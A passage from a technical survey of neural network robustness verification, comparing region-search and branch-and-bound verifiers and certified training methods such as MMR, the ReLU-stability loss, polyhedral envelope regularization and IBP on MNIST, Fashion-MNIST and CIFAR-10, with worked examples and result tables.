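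FGP can stop at the first inconclusive hyperplane or continue through the queue to look for an adversarial example elsewhere. Continuing reduced the number of unknown answers from 40 to 15 out of 400 in one test on four MNIST networks.

Fromherz and colleagues compared three methods on 100 images per network, with a 2-norm radius of 0.25 and a limit of two minutes per image. Each cell gives the median time and the share of images that the method decided either way:

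| Network | FGP | GeoCert | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 0.012 s, 95% | 11 s, 91% | 97 s, 67% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 20 | 0.17 s, 88% | 79 s, 58% | over 120 s, 0% |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 | 7.4 s, 60% | over 120 s, 20% | over 120 s, 0% |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 6.7 s, 60% | over 120 s, 27% | over 120 s, 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 layers of 200, MMR | 0.025 s, 95% | 55 s, 59% | over 120 s, 0% |
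| Fashion-MNIST, 6 layers of 200, MMR | 0.087 s, 78% | over 120 s, 33% | over 120 s, 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100, MMR | 0.057 s, 93% | over 120 s, 50% | over 120 s, 0% |

The four MNIST networks were trained adversarially instead of with MMR. FGP was at least several hundred times faster than GeoCert wherever both median runtimes are known, and it also decided more images.

The 2-norm suits FGP and is hard for mixed-integer solvers, which have to handle a quadratic constraint. The infinity norm is a fairer test, and Fromherz and colleagues used it to compare FGP with ERAN, a verifier that computes bounds first and then uses a mixed-integer solver for the images those bounds don't certify. At a radius of 0.01, ERAN decided every image for all six networks. FGP left between 4% and 8% unknown and timed out on a few more. It was still about 80 to 100 times faster than ERAN on the two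 networks trained with MMR, but slower on the MNIST network with three layers of 40. FGP has particular trouble finding adversarial examples in this norm, since a hyperplane may have many closest points and FGP tries only one. The radius is also only a tenth of the 0.1 commonly used on MNIST.

### The number of regions in the ball

If GeoCert orders faces by distance alone, it has to process every region that is closer to x than the nearest point where two classes tie. Its running time is therefore roughly the number of those regions times the time to process one.

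Searching each region takes a manageable amount of work, but the number of regions is still the main problem. Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that a region of a fully connected network has, on average, at most twice as many neighbours as there are input dimensions, for any width and depth and almost any weights. In their experiments, regions that contain data points tended to have more neighbours than the others, which adds work for a search that starts from a data point.

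The number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of how many regions the search opens. On all ten MNIST digits, GeoCert opened an average of 90 regions for the network with two layers of 20, but only 17 for the larger network with layers of 10, 50 and 10. The larger network's narrow first layer is a likely reason. All later neurons depend on just ten combinations of the pixels, so their boundaries can vary in only ten directions. The second ordering of the queue reduced the averages to 28 and 10.

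Training for larger regions shortens the search because fewer regions then fit in the ball. FGP's median time was 0.057 seconds on the 20-layer Fashion-MNIST network, which has 2,000 hidden neurons, and 7.4 seconds on the adversarially trained nine-layer MNIST network, which has 180. The larger network took less than a hundredth of the time, although this is not a controlled comparison because the datasets differ. Fromherz and colleagues had set both MMR targets to 2.5, ten times the radius they tested. The timing experiments with MMR showed that mixed-integer solvers also benefit from this training.

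Fromherz and colleagues also verified a CIFAR-10 CNN that they had trained with a penalty on unstable neurons. At a 2-norm radius of 0.1, FGP decided all 100 images, with a median time of 0.058 seconds, and found 86 of them robust. But the network classified only 27 of those 86 correctly. Even if it classified the other 14 images correctly, its accuracy on the full 100 would be only 41%. Strong enough regularization makes almost any network easy to search, but it may leave too few regions to separate the classes.

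### Branch-and-bound on neuron states

Most exact verifiers do not search by distance. They use branch-and-bound, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes as the state-of-the-art approach. For a fixed radius, it works as follows:

1. Compute a guaranteed minimum of the score gap over the whole ball, using linear bounds on the unstable neurons. If the minimum is positive, the input is robust.
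2. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into one case where it is on and one where it is off. The neuron is affine in each case, so it no longer makes the bounds loose.
3. Compute the minimum again for each case. Discard the cases where it is positive and split the others further.
4. Stop when no cases remain, which proves robustness, or when an adversarial example turns up.

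For the earlier input (1, 0.5) and a 2-norm radius of 0.7, only the second neuron is unstable. The linear bound from the section on MMR gives a minimum gap of −0.21, which is negative and so doesn't prove robustness. Splitting on that neuron shows that the gap is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 when the neuron is off and at least 3 − 0.7√17 ≈ 0.11 when it is on. Both bounds are positive, so the input is robust at this radius.

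In this example, branch-and-bound and GeoCert examine the same two regions, but in a large network they can behave very differently. A case in branch-and-bound fixes the states of only a few neurons, so a single bound can cover all the regions that agree on those states. If the first bound is already positive, the verifier needs no splits, even if the ball contains millions of regions. GeoCert would have to open every one of those regions before it could certify the same radius. However, GeoCert finds the exact distance in one run, while branch-and-bound has to test one radius after another.

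The number of cases can still grow exponentially in the worst case, and it depends heavily on which neuron the verifier splits first. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats this choice as the key to scaling. A verifier can also divide the ball into smaller pieces, but *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) favors splitting on neurons because it is more effective when inputs have many dimensions.

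Few direct comparisons exist. Mixed-integer solvers are a form of branch-and-bound, but the solver in these experiments dates from 2017. Lim and colleagues left a detailed comparison with other branch-and-bound methods to future work. Researchers have since settled on branch-and-bound for image classifiers, and α,β-CROWN also uses it.

### Region enumeration in control systems

Researchers still enumerate linear regions in 2026, mainly for networks with few inputs, and often for questions other than robustness. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) enumerate regions to prove that a physical system, such as a pendulum with a neural controller, always returns to rest. They train a ReLU network V as a Lyapunov function, which must be zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else and decreasing along every path the system can take. These conditions must hold throughout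 the domain, so the verifier must enumerate all the regions, not just those near one input.

V is affine within a region, so Hyperlyve only has to evaluate it at the region's corners to check that it is positive. To check that V decreases, Hyperlyve multiplies V's constant gradient by the system's equations of motion and runs branch-and-bound inside the region. Branch-and-bound over the entire domain would have to bound the network and the equations together, and Yarbrough and colleagues argue that such bounds quickly become loose and cause many splits. They report that Hyperlyve proves the stability of systems that leading verifiers cannot handle.

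Like LayerCert, Hyperlyve works layer by layer. The subdivisions of different cells don't depend on each other, so many processors can work on them in parallel. Yarbrough and colleagues compared it with two other enumeration tools, RPM and Relucent, with a limit of one hour:

| Network | Inputs | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander control | 8 | 734 | 3.8 s | 36.5 s | 4.6 s |
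| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 39,835 | 350 s | 1,212 s | 8.0 s |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 280,217 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 78 s |
| Rejoin control | 8 | 6,370,164 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 940 s |

Hyperlyve's advertised speed-up of more than 150 times is over Relucent on the collision-avoidance network. The speed-up over RPM on the same network is 44 times, and on very small problems Hyperlyve is sometimes slower than the other tools. Listing all the regions of the collision-avoidance network now takes eight seconds. This network comes from the same application as the ones on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex in 2017.

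Some problems require checking only some of the regions. A barrier certificate is a function whose zero surface separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. To verify one, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) starts in a region that the surface passes through and moves only to neighbouring regions that the surface also passes through. This search finds all such regions if the surface is connected.

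The networks in Yarbrough and colleagues' enumeration benchmark have at most eight inputs. Hyperlyve finds the faces of a region by computing a convex hull, and with m hyperplanes and p inputs the computation can grow like m raised to the power p/2. The exponent is 4 for eight inputs and 392 for an MNIST image. Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programs, which GeoCert already used, to work better in higher dimensions.

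## Replacing exact regions with bounds over the whole ball

Searching region by region is slow when the perturbation ball overlaps many regions. A verifier can avoid the search by computing, for each neuron, a range that contains every value its input takes on the ball. If the whole range has one sign, the neuron is stable. If the range contains zero in its interior, the verifier treats the neuron as unstable and bounds its ReLU with straight lines above and below. The resulting bounds on the score gap hold throughout the ball, however many region boundaries cross it.

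Two training methods build on such bounds. One penalizes neurons whose range includes both positive and negative values, which roughly corresponds to the region term of MMR. The other penalizes inputs close to a hyperplane that bounds the score gap, which roughly corresponds to MMR's decision term.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes the ranges layer by layer. Let a first-layer neuron have the input w·z + b. By Hölder's inequality, its exact lower and upper bounds on the p-norm ball of radius ε around x are

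l = w·x + b − ε‖w‖_q and u = w·x + b + ε‖w‖_q.

ReLU turns the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u). In the next layer, interval arithmetic assumes the worst for each incoming value separately. Split the weight matrix into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻, and let the previous layer's outputs lie between l′ and u′. Then the new bounds are

l = W⁺l′ + W⁻u′ + b and u = W⁺u′ + W⁻l′ + b.

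Repeating the same step up to the last layer gives a lower bound on every score gap. The whole procedure takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

The bounds can be loose because interval arithmetic ignores that neurons share inputs. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, give an example in which an input z lies between 0 and 1 and two neurons receive z + 2 and 2 − z. The first neuron's output lies between 2 and 3 and the second's between 1 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts the sum between 3 and 5. But both neurons are always on, so the sum is always 4. Xiao and colleagues therefore use an improved version of interval arithmetic that substitutes the formula of any neuron that is certainly on, so the two copies of z cancel.

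The bounds get looser with depth. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, writes the width of each neuron's range as a sum of the previous layer's widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so the terms cannot cancel.

Exact verifiers need these ranges too. Tjeng and colleagues first apply interval arithmetic and solve a linear program for a tighter bound only if the neuron's sign is still undecided. In their measurements, verification time depended much more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network:

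| MNIST network, ε = 0.1 in the infinity norm | Hidden neurons | Possibly unstable, on average | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Small CNN, Wong and Kolter | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Large CNN, Wong and Kolter | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |

The large CNN has ten times as many neurons as the adversarially trained one, but the solver handled it in a third of the time. The networks also differed in how many competing classes the bounds could rule out in advance, which affects the time.

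### Linear relaxation of an unstable neuron

Interval arithmetic keeps only two numbers per neuron. Linear relaxation keeps two affine functions of the network's input, so terms that come from the same pixel can cancel. For a neuron with input t between l and u, the lines are:

- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is off, and both lines are 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on, and both lines are t.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line is u(t − l)/(u − l), which joins the ReLU's values at the two ends. One possible lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin.

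The upper bound on a later neuron uses the upper line of each incoming neuron with a positive weight and the lower line of each one with a negative weight. The result is an affine function of the network's input, and the dual norm gives its largest value on the ball. The lower bound swaps the two lines and uses the smallest value on the ball. The procedure bounds each layer in turn until it reaches the score gap.

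Take the second neuron of the four-region network, whose score gap is g = 2 − ReLU(x₁) − 4 ReLU(x₂ − 1). On the 2-norm ball of radius 0.7 around (1, 0.5), the neuron's input t = x₂ − 1 lies between l = −1.2 and u = 0.2. The upper line is (t + 1.2)/7, or (x₂ + 0.2)/7. The first neuron stays on, so the gap on the ball is at least

2 − x₁ − (4/7)(x₂ + 0.2).

This function equals 0.6 at (1, 0.5) and has a gradient of length 1.152, so its minimum on the ball is 0.6 − 0.7 × 1.152 ≈ −0.21. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 2 − 1.7 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.5, because it lets both coordinates take their worst values at once, although the corner (1.7, 1.2) lies outside the ball. The true minimum is 0.11, so the input is robust, but neither method can prove it because both bounds are negative. The relaxation bound is closer to the true minimum.

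The upper line is farthest from the ReLU at t = 0, where the difference is −ul/(u − l), or 0.17 in the example. This difference shrinks to zero as either bound approaches zero. The upper line therefore adds little error for a neuron that switches only near the edge of the ball, and the most for one that switches in the middle.

The same lines appear inside a mixed-integer solver. Tjeng and colleagues describe an unstable ReLU with output y by the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ ua and y ≤ t − l(1 − a), where a is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line. Tighter ranges therefore speed up the solver by leaving fewer variables to branch on and giving a better bound at every step of the search.

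### The ReLU-stability loss

Xiao and colleagues set out to train networks that an exact verifier can handle quickly. A neuron is stable if its bounds l and u have the same sign, so the natural quantity to maximize is sign(l) × sign(u). Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which makes it useless for training. They replaced it with a smooth penalty for each neuron,

−tanh(1 + ul),

and added the sum over all hidden neurons to the loss for adversarial training. The term approaches 1 when ul is very negative and −1 when ul is large and positive. For the second neuron in the example above, ul = −0.24 and the term is −0.64. If training moved the neuron's boundary up from x₂ = 1 to x₂ = 1.5, both bounds would be negative and the term would fall to −0.91.

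For a first-layer neuron, the penalty is closely related to MMR. Let r be the distance from x to the neuron's hyperplane, so that |w·x + b| = r‖w‖_q. Multiplying the two bounds gives

ul = (w·x + b)² − ε²‖w‖_q² = ‖w‖_q²(r² − ε²).

The product is positive exactly when the hyperplane is farther away than ε, and the penalty falls as r grows, as MMR's region term does. In deeper layers the two methods differ, because MMR can miss a neuron that switches only after others have switched. The bounds detect every such neuron, but they may also penalize stable neurons.

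The factor ‖w‖_q² creates a weakness that MMR doesn't have. Dividing the second neuron's incoming weight and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weight by ten changes neither the network's function nor where the neuron switches. But the neuron's term falls from −0.64 to −0.76, nearly the value at which a neuron becomes stable. Xiao and colleagues also penalized the sum of the absolute weights, which can discourage this kind of rescaling.

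Tsay raises another objection, that the loss ignores how far a neuron is from being stable. A range from −1.2 to 0.2 and a range from −0.49 to 0.49 have nearly the same product, but the first neuron needs a shift of only 0.2 to become stable. Tsay penalizes the smaller of |l| and u instead. In that work, an optimization solver searches for the best input to a network that approximates a more complicated function, so the bounds cover the whole input domain. Tsay's set of penalties reduced solving times by up to four orders of magnitude.

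### Fewer unstable neurons and faster proofs

Xiao and colleagues added their changes to adversarial training one at a time. These are the results for the small MNIST CNN at ε = 0.1 in the infinity norm, with Tjeng and colleagues' solver as the verifier:

| Training, cumulative | Unstable neurons | Average solving time | Certified robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 81.0% |
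| Penalty on absolute weights | 505 | 22 s | 17.8% |
| Removal of very small weights | 503 | 11.7 s | 10.9% |
| Removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 278 | 6.4 s | 8.4% |
| ReLU-stability loss | 101 | 0.49 s | 5.7% |

(The first row covers only 100 images with a limit of one hour each. The others cover all 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes.)

Most of the improvement came before the ReLU-stability loss was added, when an ordinary penalty on the weights removed two thirds of the unstable neurons and made verification practical. Adding the loss made verification 13 times faster, and the error on unperturbed images rose from 1.06% to 1.32%. With a larger weight on the loss, verification was 65 times faster than without the loss, but accuracy fell by one percentage point.

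The next table compares the last two rows of the procedure, without and with the loss, in every setting that Xiao and colleagues tested:

| Dataset and radius | Unstable neurons | Solving time | Error on unperturbed images | Certified robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.4 → 0.5 s | 1.1% → 1.3% | 8.4% → 5.7% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.4 → 1.1 s | 1.6% → 1.9% | 13.6% → 10.2% |
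| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.8 → 2.8 s | 2.3% → 2.7% | 22.0% → 19.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.8 → 13.5 s | 35.4% → 38.9% | 54.5% → 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.9 → 22.3 s | 49.3% → 59.6% | 92.9% → 79.7% |

As with MMR, the gain is in how much robustness a verifier can prove. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the robust test error was at least 5.55% without the loss and 5.62% with it, so the two networks may be equally robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the error is between 68.7% and 92.9% without the loss and between 77.3% and 79.7% with it, so the network trained with it could well be the less robust one.

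The tightness of the bounds used in training also matters. In the third hidden layer of the MNIST network trained with the loss at radius 0.1, the average number of unstable neurons was 15 according to the exact verifier, 19 according to the improved interval arithmetic, and 34 according to the simple version. When Xiao and colleagues trained with the simple version, the certified error at radius 0.1 was still 5.7%, but at 0.2 and 0.3 it rose to 14.5% and 23.3%. At those two radii, the networks had higher certified error and more unstable neurons than networks trained without the loss.

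Croce and colleagues compared their results with these on the same small CNN. On MNIST, MMR with adversarial training had the lower certified error. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the certified errors were almost equal, 54.2% and 54.1%, but the MMR network misclassified 35.4% of unperturbed images, compared with 38.9% for the other network. They tested their own networks on 1,000 images and took the other figures from the full test sets, so small differences mean little.

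In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) replace the bounds with a gradient search. They search the ball for an input that makes the hidden layers behave as differently as possible from their behavior at x, and they penalize the difference. Interval arithmetic overcounts the neurons that switch within the ball, but this search can miss some. They argue that the ReLU-stability loss ties a network to one radius, because the bounds change with the radius. They report verification speed-ups of up to 450% and networks that stay easy to verify at several radii.

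*Training for Verification* adapts several earlier methods and reports a large increase in stable neurons without a loss of accuracy. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) uses the fact that a neuron may be unstable on the whole ball but stable on the part that a branch-and-bound verifier is currently examining. This method does not change training.

### A certificate from a polyhedral envelope

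The ReLU-stability loss concerns only the hidden neurons. Liu and colleagues apply the geometry of the region theorem to the bound on the score gap itself. For each competing class s, linear relaxation on the ball of radius ε gives an affine function h_s with

g_s(z) ≥ h_s(z) for every z in the ball.

The hyperplanes h_s = 0 form what they call a polyhedral envelope. Inside the ball, no point with h_s > 0 for every s can be misclassified. Let d be the distance from x to the nearest of these hyperplanes,

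d = min over s ≠ c of h_s(x) / ‖∇h_s‖_q,

and set d to zero if any h_s(x) is negative. Then no perturbation with a norm below min(ε, d) changes the class.

The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which gives h_s(x + δ) ≥ h_s(x) − ‖∇h_s‖_q‖δ‖_p > 0 for every s when ‖δ‖_p < d. If also ‖δ‖_p < ε, then x + δ lies in the ball, where g_s ≥ h_s, so g_s(x + δ) > 0. The formula resembles the one for d_D, which uses the affine function of a single region, but h_s bounds the gap in every region that the ball touches.

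A fixed-radius verifier based on the same relaxation accepts the input if d ≥ ε and otherwise reports nothing. The envelope still certifies the smaller radius d. The four-region network shows the difference at (1, 0.5), where the true 2-norm distance to the nearest tie is 0.73:

| Radius ε of the ball | Distance d | Envelope certificate | Fixed-radius verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
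| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.52 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 | none |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | none |

A larger ball widens the second neuron's range and loosens the bound, so d falls as ε grows. The best certificate comes from the radius at which d = ε, about 0.645 here. The first row, with ε = d_B = 0.5, corresponds to the region theorem. No neuron is unstable at that radius, so h is the local affine function and d equals d_D. The same holds for deeper networks if the relaxation carries its affine functions all the way back to the input. With ε = d_B, the envelope therefore reproduces the theorem's guarantee, min(d_B, d_D).

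Partial credit also speeds up the search for the best radius. Suppose a binary search starts with the interval from 0 to 1.4 and tries 0.7. If an ordinary verifier fails, its result shows only that the best radius is below 0.7. The envelope also shows that the radius is at least 0.52, which leaves an interval of length 0.18 instead of 0.7. Liu and colleagues report savings of about 25% for one-layer networks and 10% for CNNs in the infinity norm. The largest saving was in the 2-norm, on a one-layer MNIST network trained with MMR, where the average number of steps fell from 14 to 5.9.

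With the radius fixed in advance, between 10% and 20% of the CIFAR-10 test images received no certificate from the ordinary verifier but received a positive one from the envelope. The gain is largest where the ordinary verifier does badly. For an adversarially trained MNIST CNN with ε = 0.1, the average certified radius rose from 0.008 to 0.019, while for Wong and Kolter's CNN it rose only from 0.096 to 0.097.

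### Polyhedral envelope regularization

To train with the envelope, Liu and colleagues let the distance become negative when h_s(x) is negative, as MMR does for misclassified points. They sort the signed distances from smallest to largest, d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ …, and add the penalty

λ Σ_{i ≤ 4} max(0, 1 − d_i/γ)

to the classification loss. This is polyhedral envelope regularization, or PER. The target γ is usually 1.5 times the radius they want to certify. It has the same form as MMR's decision term, but there is no region term, because a neuron that switches inside the ball already loosens h_s and so tends to shorten the distances.

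PER is therefore sensitive to a steep neighbouring region, while MMR is not. If we replace the weight 4 in the four-region network with k and set γ = 1 and ε = 0.7, the PER term (without λ) at (1, 0.5) is 0.23 for k = 2, 0.48 for k = 4 and 0.87 for k = 8. MMR with targets of 1 is 0.5 in all three cases, and the ReLU-stability loss doesn't depend on k either. An optimizer can lower the PER term by moving the region boundary farther from the point or by making the region beyond it less steep.

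Liu and colleagues tried two ways of computing h_s. The tighter one follows CROWN, a linear relaxation method, and takes about as many operations as Wong and Kolter's method. The faster one computes each layer's bounds only from the layer before it and takes about as many operations as MMR. To save memory, they applied the penalty to only 20 of the 100 images in each MNIST batch for the CNNs, and to 10 on CIFAR-10.

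They also combined PER with adversarial training by measuring the distances to the same hyperplanes from a PGD adversarial example instead of the original image. A method that trains directly on a worst-case bound has no comparable point to replace, so it can't be combined with adversarial training in this way. When they added an adversarial loss to Wong and Kolter's loss, the certified error of an MNIST CNN under linear relaxation rose from 4.4% to 8.1%.

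### Training methods compared on shared networks

For the main comparison, Liu and colleagues downloaded Croce and colleagues' released networks for MMR and for Wong and Kolter's method and trained the others themselves. Two of these are interval methods. Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains on the interval bounds of the scores, and CROWN-IBP uses interval arithmetic for the hidden layers and linear relaxation for the last step. Each cell gives the error on unperturbed images, the error under PGD and the certified robust error from the mixed-integer solver, in percent, for the infinity norm:

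| Training | MNIST, one layer, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, CNN, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, CNN, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.42 / 9.00 / 100 | 1.02 / 4.75 / 100 | 27.04 / 48.53 / 88.50 |
| Wong and Kolter | 2.26 / 8.59 / 10.90 | 1.21 / 3.03 / 4.40 | 39.27 / 46.60 / 48.00 |
| IBP | 1.65 / 9.67 / 12.36 | 1.51 / 4.43 / 5.23 | 46.74 / 56.38 / 58.80 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.98 / 9.50 / 11.39 | 1.85 / 4.28 / 4.83 | 58.32 / 63.56 / 65.44 |
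| MMR | 2.11 / 17.82 / 24.90 | 1.65 / 6.07 / 6.10 | 34.59 / 57.17 / 61.00 |
| MMR and adversarial | 2.04 / 10.39 / 14.10 | 1.19 / 3.35 / 3.60 | 35.36 / 49.27 / 54.20 |
| PER, tighter bounds | 1.60 / 7.45 / 7.69 | 1.44 / 3.44 / 3.62 | 39.21 / 50.98 / 52.70 |
| PER, tighter bounds, and adversarial | 1.81 / 7.73 / 8.22 | 0.50 / 2.02 / 2.21 | 28.87 / 43.55 / 48.43 |
| PER, faster bounds | 1.60 / 6.28 / 8.10 | 1.03 / 2.40 / 2.52 | 29.34 / 51.54 / 54.87 |
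| PER, faster bounds, and adversarial | 1.54 / 7.15 / 8.48 | 0.48 / 1.29 / 1.47 | 26.66 / 43.35 / 47.87 |

PER has the lowest certified error in all three columns. On CIFAR-10, the best PER network has a certified error of 47.87% and misclassifies 26.66% of unperturbed images, compared with 54.20% and 35.36% for MMR with adversarial training. PER therefore lowers certified error here without losing accuracy on unperturbed images. The PGD errors are lower too, which suggests that the network is also more robust.

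On CIFAR-10, PER clearly improves on Wong and Kolter's method in its error on unperturbed images, which is almost 13 percentage points lower. The certified errors are practically equal, at 47.87% for PER and 48.00% for Wong and Kolter's method. These two figures may also come from different numbers of images, because the older networks' certified errors match those that Croce and colleagues measured on only 1,000 images, and a figure such as 47.87% requires a larger sample.

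Liu and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the penalty. PER stops acting on an image once its distances reach the target, while Wong and Kolter's loss keeps rewarding a larger worst-case gap even for images that are already safe. The certified radii in the PER network cluster just above 2/255, whereas many in Wong and Kolter's network are larger than necessary. The PER network's parameters also have a Euclidean norm of 94.6, about five times that of Wong and Kolter's. The weight λ must still be chosen carefully, because the certified error falls and then rises as λ grows.

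Two details complicate the comparison in the table. Liu and colleagues describe their CNN as identical to Croce and colleagues', but they list 32 filters in the first layer and 16 in the second, the reverse of the original order. They also trained the interval methods on only a sample of each batch to save memory, which they say greatly hurt these methods on CIFAR-10. A published interval-based result for the same architecture, trained without that shortcut, has a certified error of 52.57%, which is much better than the 65.44% in the table but still worse than the best PER network.

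MMR requires a piecewise linear network, but PER also works with sigmoid and tanh because both functions have linear bounds. On one-layer MNIST networks with these functions, PER's best certified errors were 11.9% and 11.4%, slightly below the 12.5% and 11.8% of CROWN-IBP.

### Whether region certificates are trivial in practice

Liu and colleagues considered the region theorem's certificates trivial in practice, so they left them out of their tables. The earlier results for networks trained with MMR are consistent with this view for CNNs, but not for all fully connected networks. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that Croce and colleagues relied on other verifiers.

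But a weak certificate doesn't make the corresponding penalty a bad one, and PER is evidence of this. Its headline result also comes from the mixed-integer solver. These are the certified errors for the CIFAR-10 CNNs when linear relaxation, which is equivalent to the envelope at a fixed radius, has to provide the proof:

| Training | Linear relaxation | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | 53.81% | 48.00% |
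| MMR and adversarial | 59.91% | 54.20% |
| PER, tighter bounds, and adversarial | 56.59% | 48.43% |
| PER, faster bounds, and adversarial | 57.72% | 47.87% |

With its own certificate, PER does worse than Wong and Kolter's method by about three percentage points. Croce and colleagues also trained with one certificate and verified with a stronger one. The main difference is that the envelope still gives a useful guarantee when a few neurons switch. In the 2-norm, however, where Liu and colleagues did not use the mixed-integer solver, PER had the lowest certified error on CIFAR-10, at 46.7% under linear relaxation compared with 49.0% for Wong and Kolter's method.

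No type of bound is best for every network. On the MNIST CNN trained with IBP, linear relaxation gave a certified error of 23.9%, but interval arithmetic gave 8.1%. This is possible because the lower line that linear relaxation uses for an unstable neuron falls below zero. In the example with t between −1.2 and 0.2, the line t/7 goes down to −0.17, whereas interval arithmetic keeps the lower bound on the ReLU's output at zero.

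### Larger radii

The results above are for small perturbations. Liu and colleagues also trained a larger MNIST network, with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, for infinity-norm radii up to 0.4. The certified errors from the mixed-integer solver were:

| Training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 3.90% | 7.25% | 11.28% | 18.58% |
| PER, tighter bounds, and adversarial | 3.52% | 7.09% | 11.34% | 20.12% |
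| PER, faster bounds, and adversarial | 3.58% | 7.05% | 11.42% | 21.02% |

PER is slightly better at 0.1 and 0.2, the methods are nearly tied at 0.3, and CROWN-IBP is clearly better at 0.4. Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to two effects. In a small ball most neurons are stable, so their lines are exact and the linear bounds are accurate. In a large ball more neurons switch, and earlier studies had found that a loss based on linear relaxation is then less smooth and harder to minimize than one based on the cruder interval bounds.

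## Networks whose linear regions grow without a region penalty

The networks trained with MMR had larger regions and were easier to verify, and some were more robust. But MMR also changed their slopes and accuracy, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of region size. Other networks develop large regions around the data even though their training loss has no term for region boundaries. Studying them is another way to learn whether large regions cause robustness, merely accompany it, or only make it easier to prove.

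Region size can affect robustness. In the four-region network, moving the second neuron's boundary from x₂ = 1 to x₂ = 1.5 changes no slopes but increases the 2-norm distance from (1, 0.5) to the nearest adversarial example from 0.73 to 1. If the neighbouring region were less steep, the same move might not increase this distance.

Smaller regions can also make robustness harder to prove without making the network less robust. Suppose we add two hidden neurons to the original network that both receive x₂ − 0.6 and have output weights 4 and −4. Their contributions cancel, so the network computes the same function, but the region distance at (1, 0.5) shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. For the original network, interval arithmetic proved a score gap of at least 0.7 on the infinity-norm ball of radius 0.3 around this point. With the new neurons, it bounds each contribution separately, so the lower bound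 falls to −0.1, which is too low to prove robustness.

### Training on interval bounds

Most certified training today builds on interval bound propagation (IBP). For each image, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound l_s on the score gap to every competing class s, valid on the whole ball. IBP puts these bounds into the cross-entropy loss in place of the gaps:

log(1 + Σ over s ≠ c of e^(−l_s)).

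The loss falls whenever a gap grows, so its value at the lower bounds is never less than the worst-case loss on the ball.

Minimizing this loss tends to enlarge regions. Suppose the second neuron of the four-region network switches at x₂ = c and has an output weight of −k. On the infinity-norm ball of radius 0.7 around (1, 0.5), x₁ reaches 1.7 and x₂ reaches 1.2, so for c between 0.5 and 1.2 the lower bound on the gap is

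0.3 − k(1.2 − c).

For k = 4 and c = 1 the bound is −0.5, and the loss is 0.974. Gradient descent lowers k and raises c, which makes the neighbouring region less steep and moves it farther away. Once c reaches 1.2, the neuron is off throughout the ball, the bound is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554. A neuron that is always on would still widen the interval, so minimising the IBP loss favours turning neurons off altogether.

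IBP is hard to optimize if training starts at the full perturbation radius. *CTBENCH*, a benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), therefore raises the radius from zero to its target over the first 80 epochs for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and over the first 120 at 8/255. It also scales the initial weights so that the intervals do not widen too quickly from layer to layer. The resulting networks are easy to verify but not very accurate. At 2/255, IBP reaches 67.49% accuracy on unperturbed images, compared with 91.27% for ordinary training of the same architecture.

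### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Later methods train on a closer estimate of the true worst-case loss, which is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. They rely on a branch-and-bound verifier to prove robustness after training.

SABR, published by Müller and colleagues in 2023, applies interval arithmetic to a small box instead of the whole ball. It first runs PGD to find a harmful point, then places a box of radius λε around it, shifted if necessary to stay inside the ball. In the example above with λ = 0.1, if the attack finds (1.7, 1.2), the box has radius 0.07 and centre (1.63, 1.13). Both neurons are on throughout this box, and its lower bound of −0.5 is the true minimum on the ball. But if the attack stalls at (1.7, 0.5), the box around that point gives a bound of 0.3, and training misses the negative values elsewhere in the ball. Mao and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for ε = 2/255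 and λ = 0.7 for ε = 8/255.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, mixes two losses instead:

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × IBP loss.

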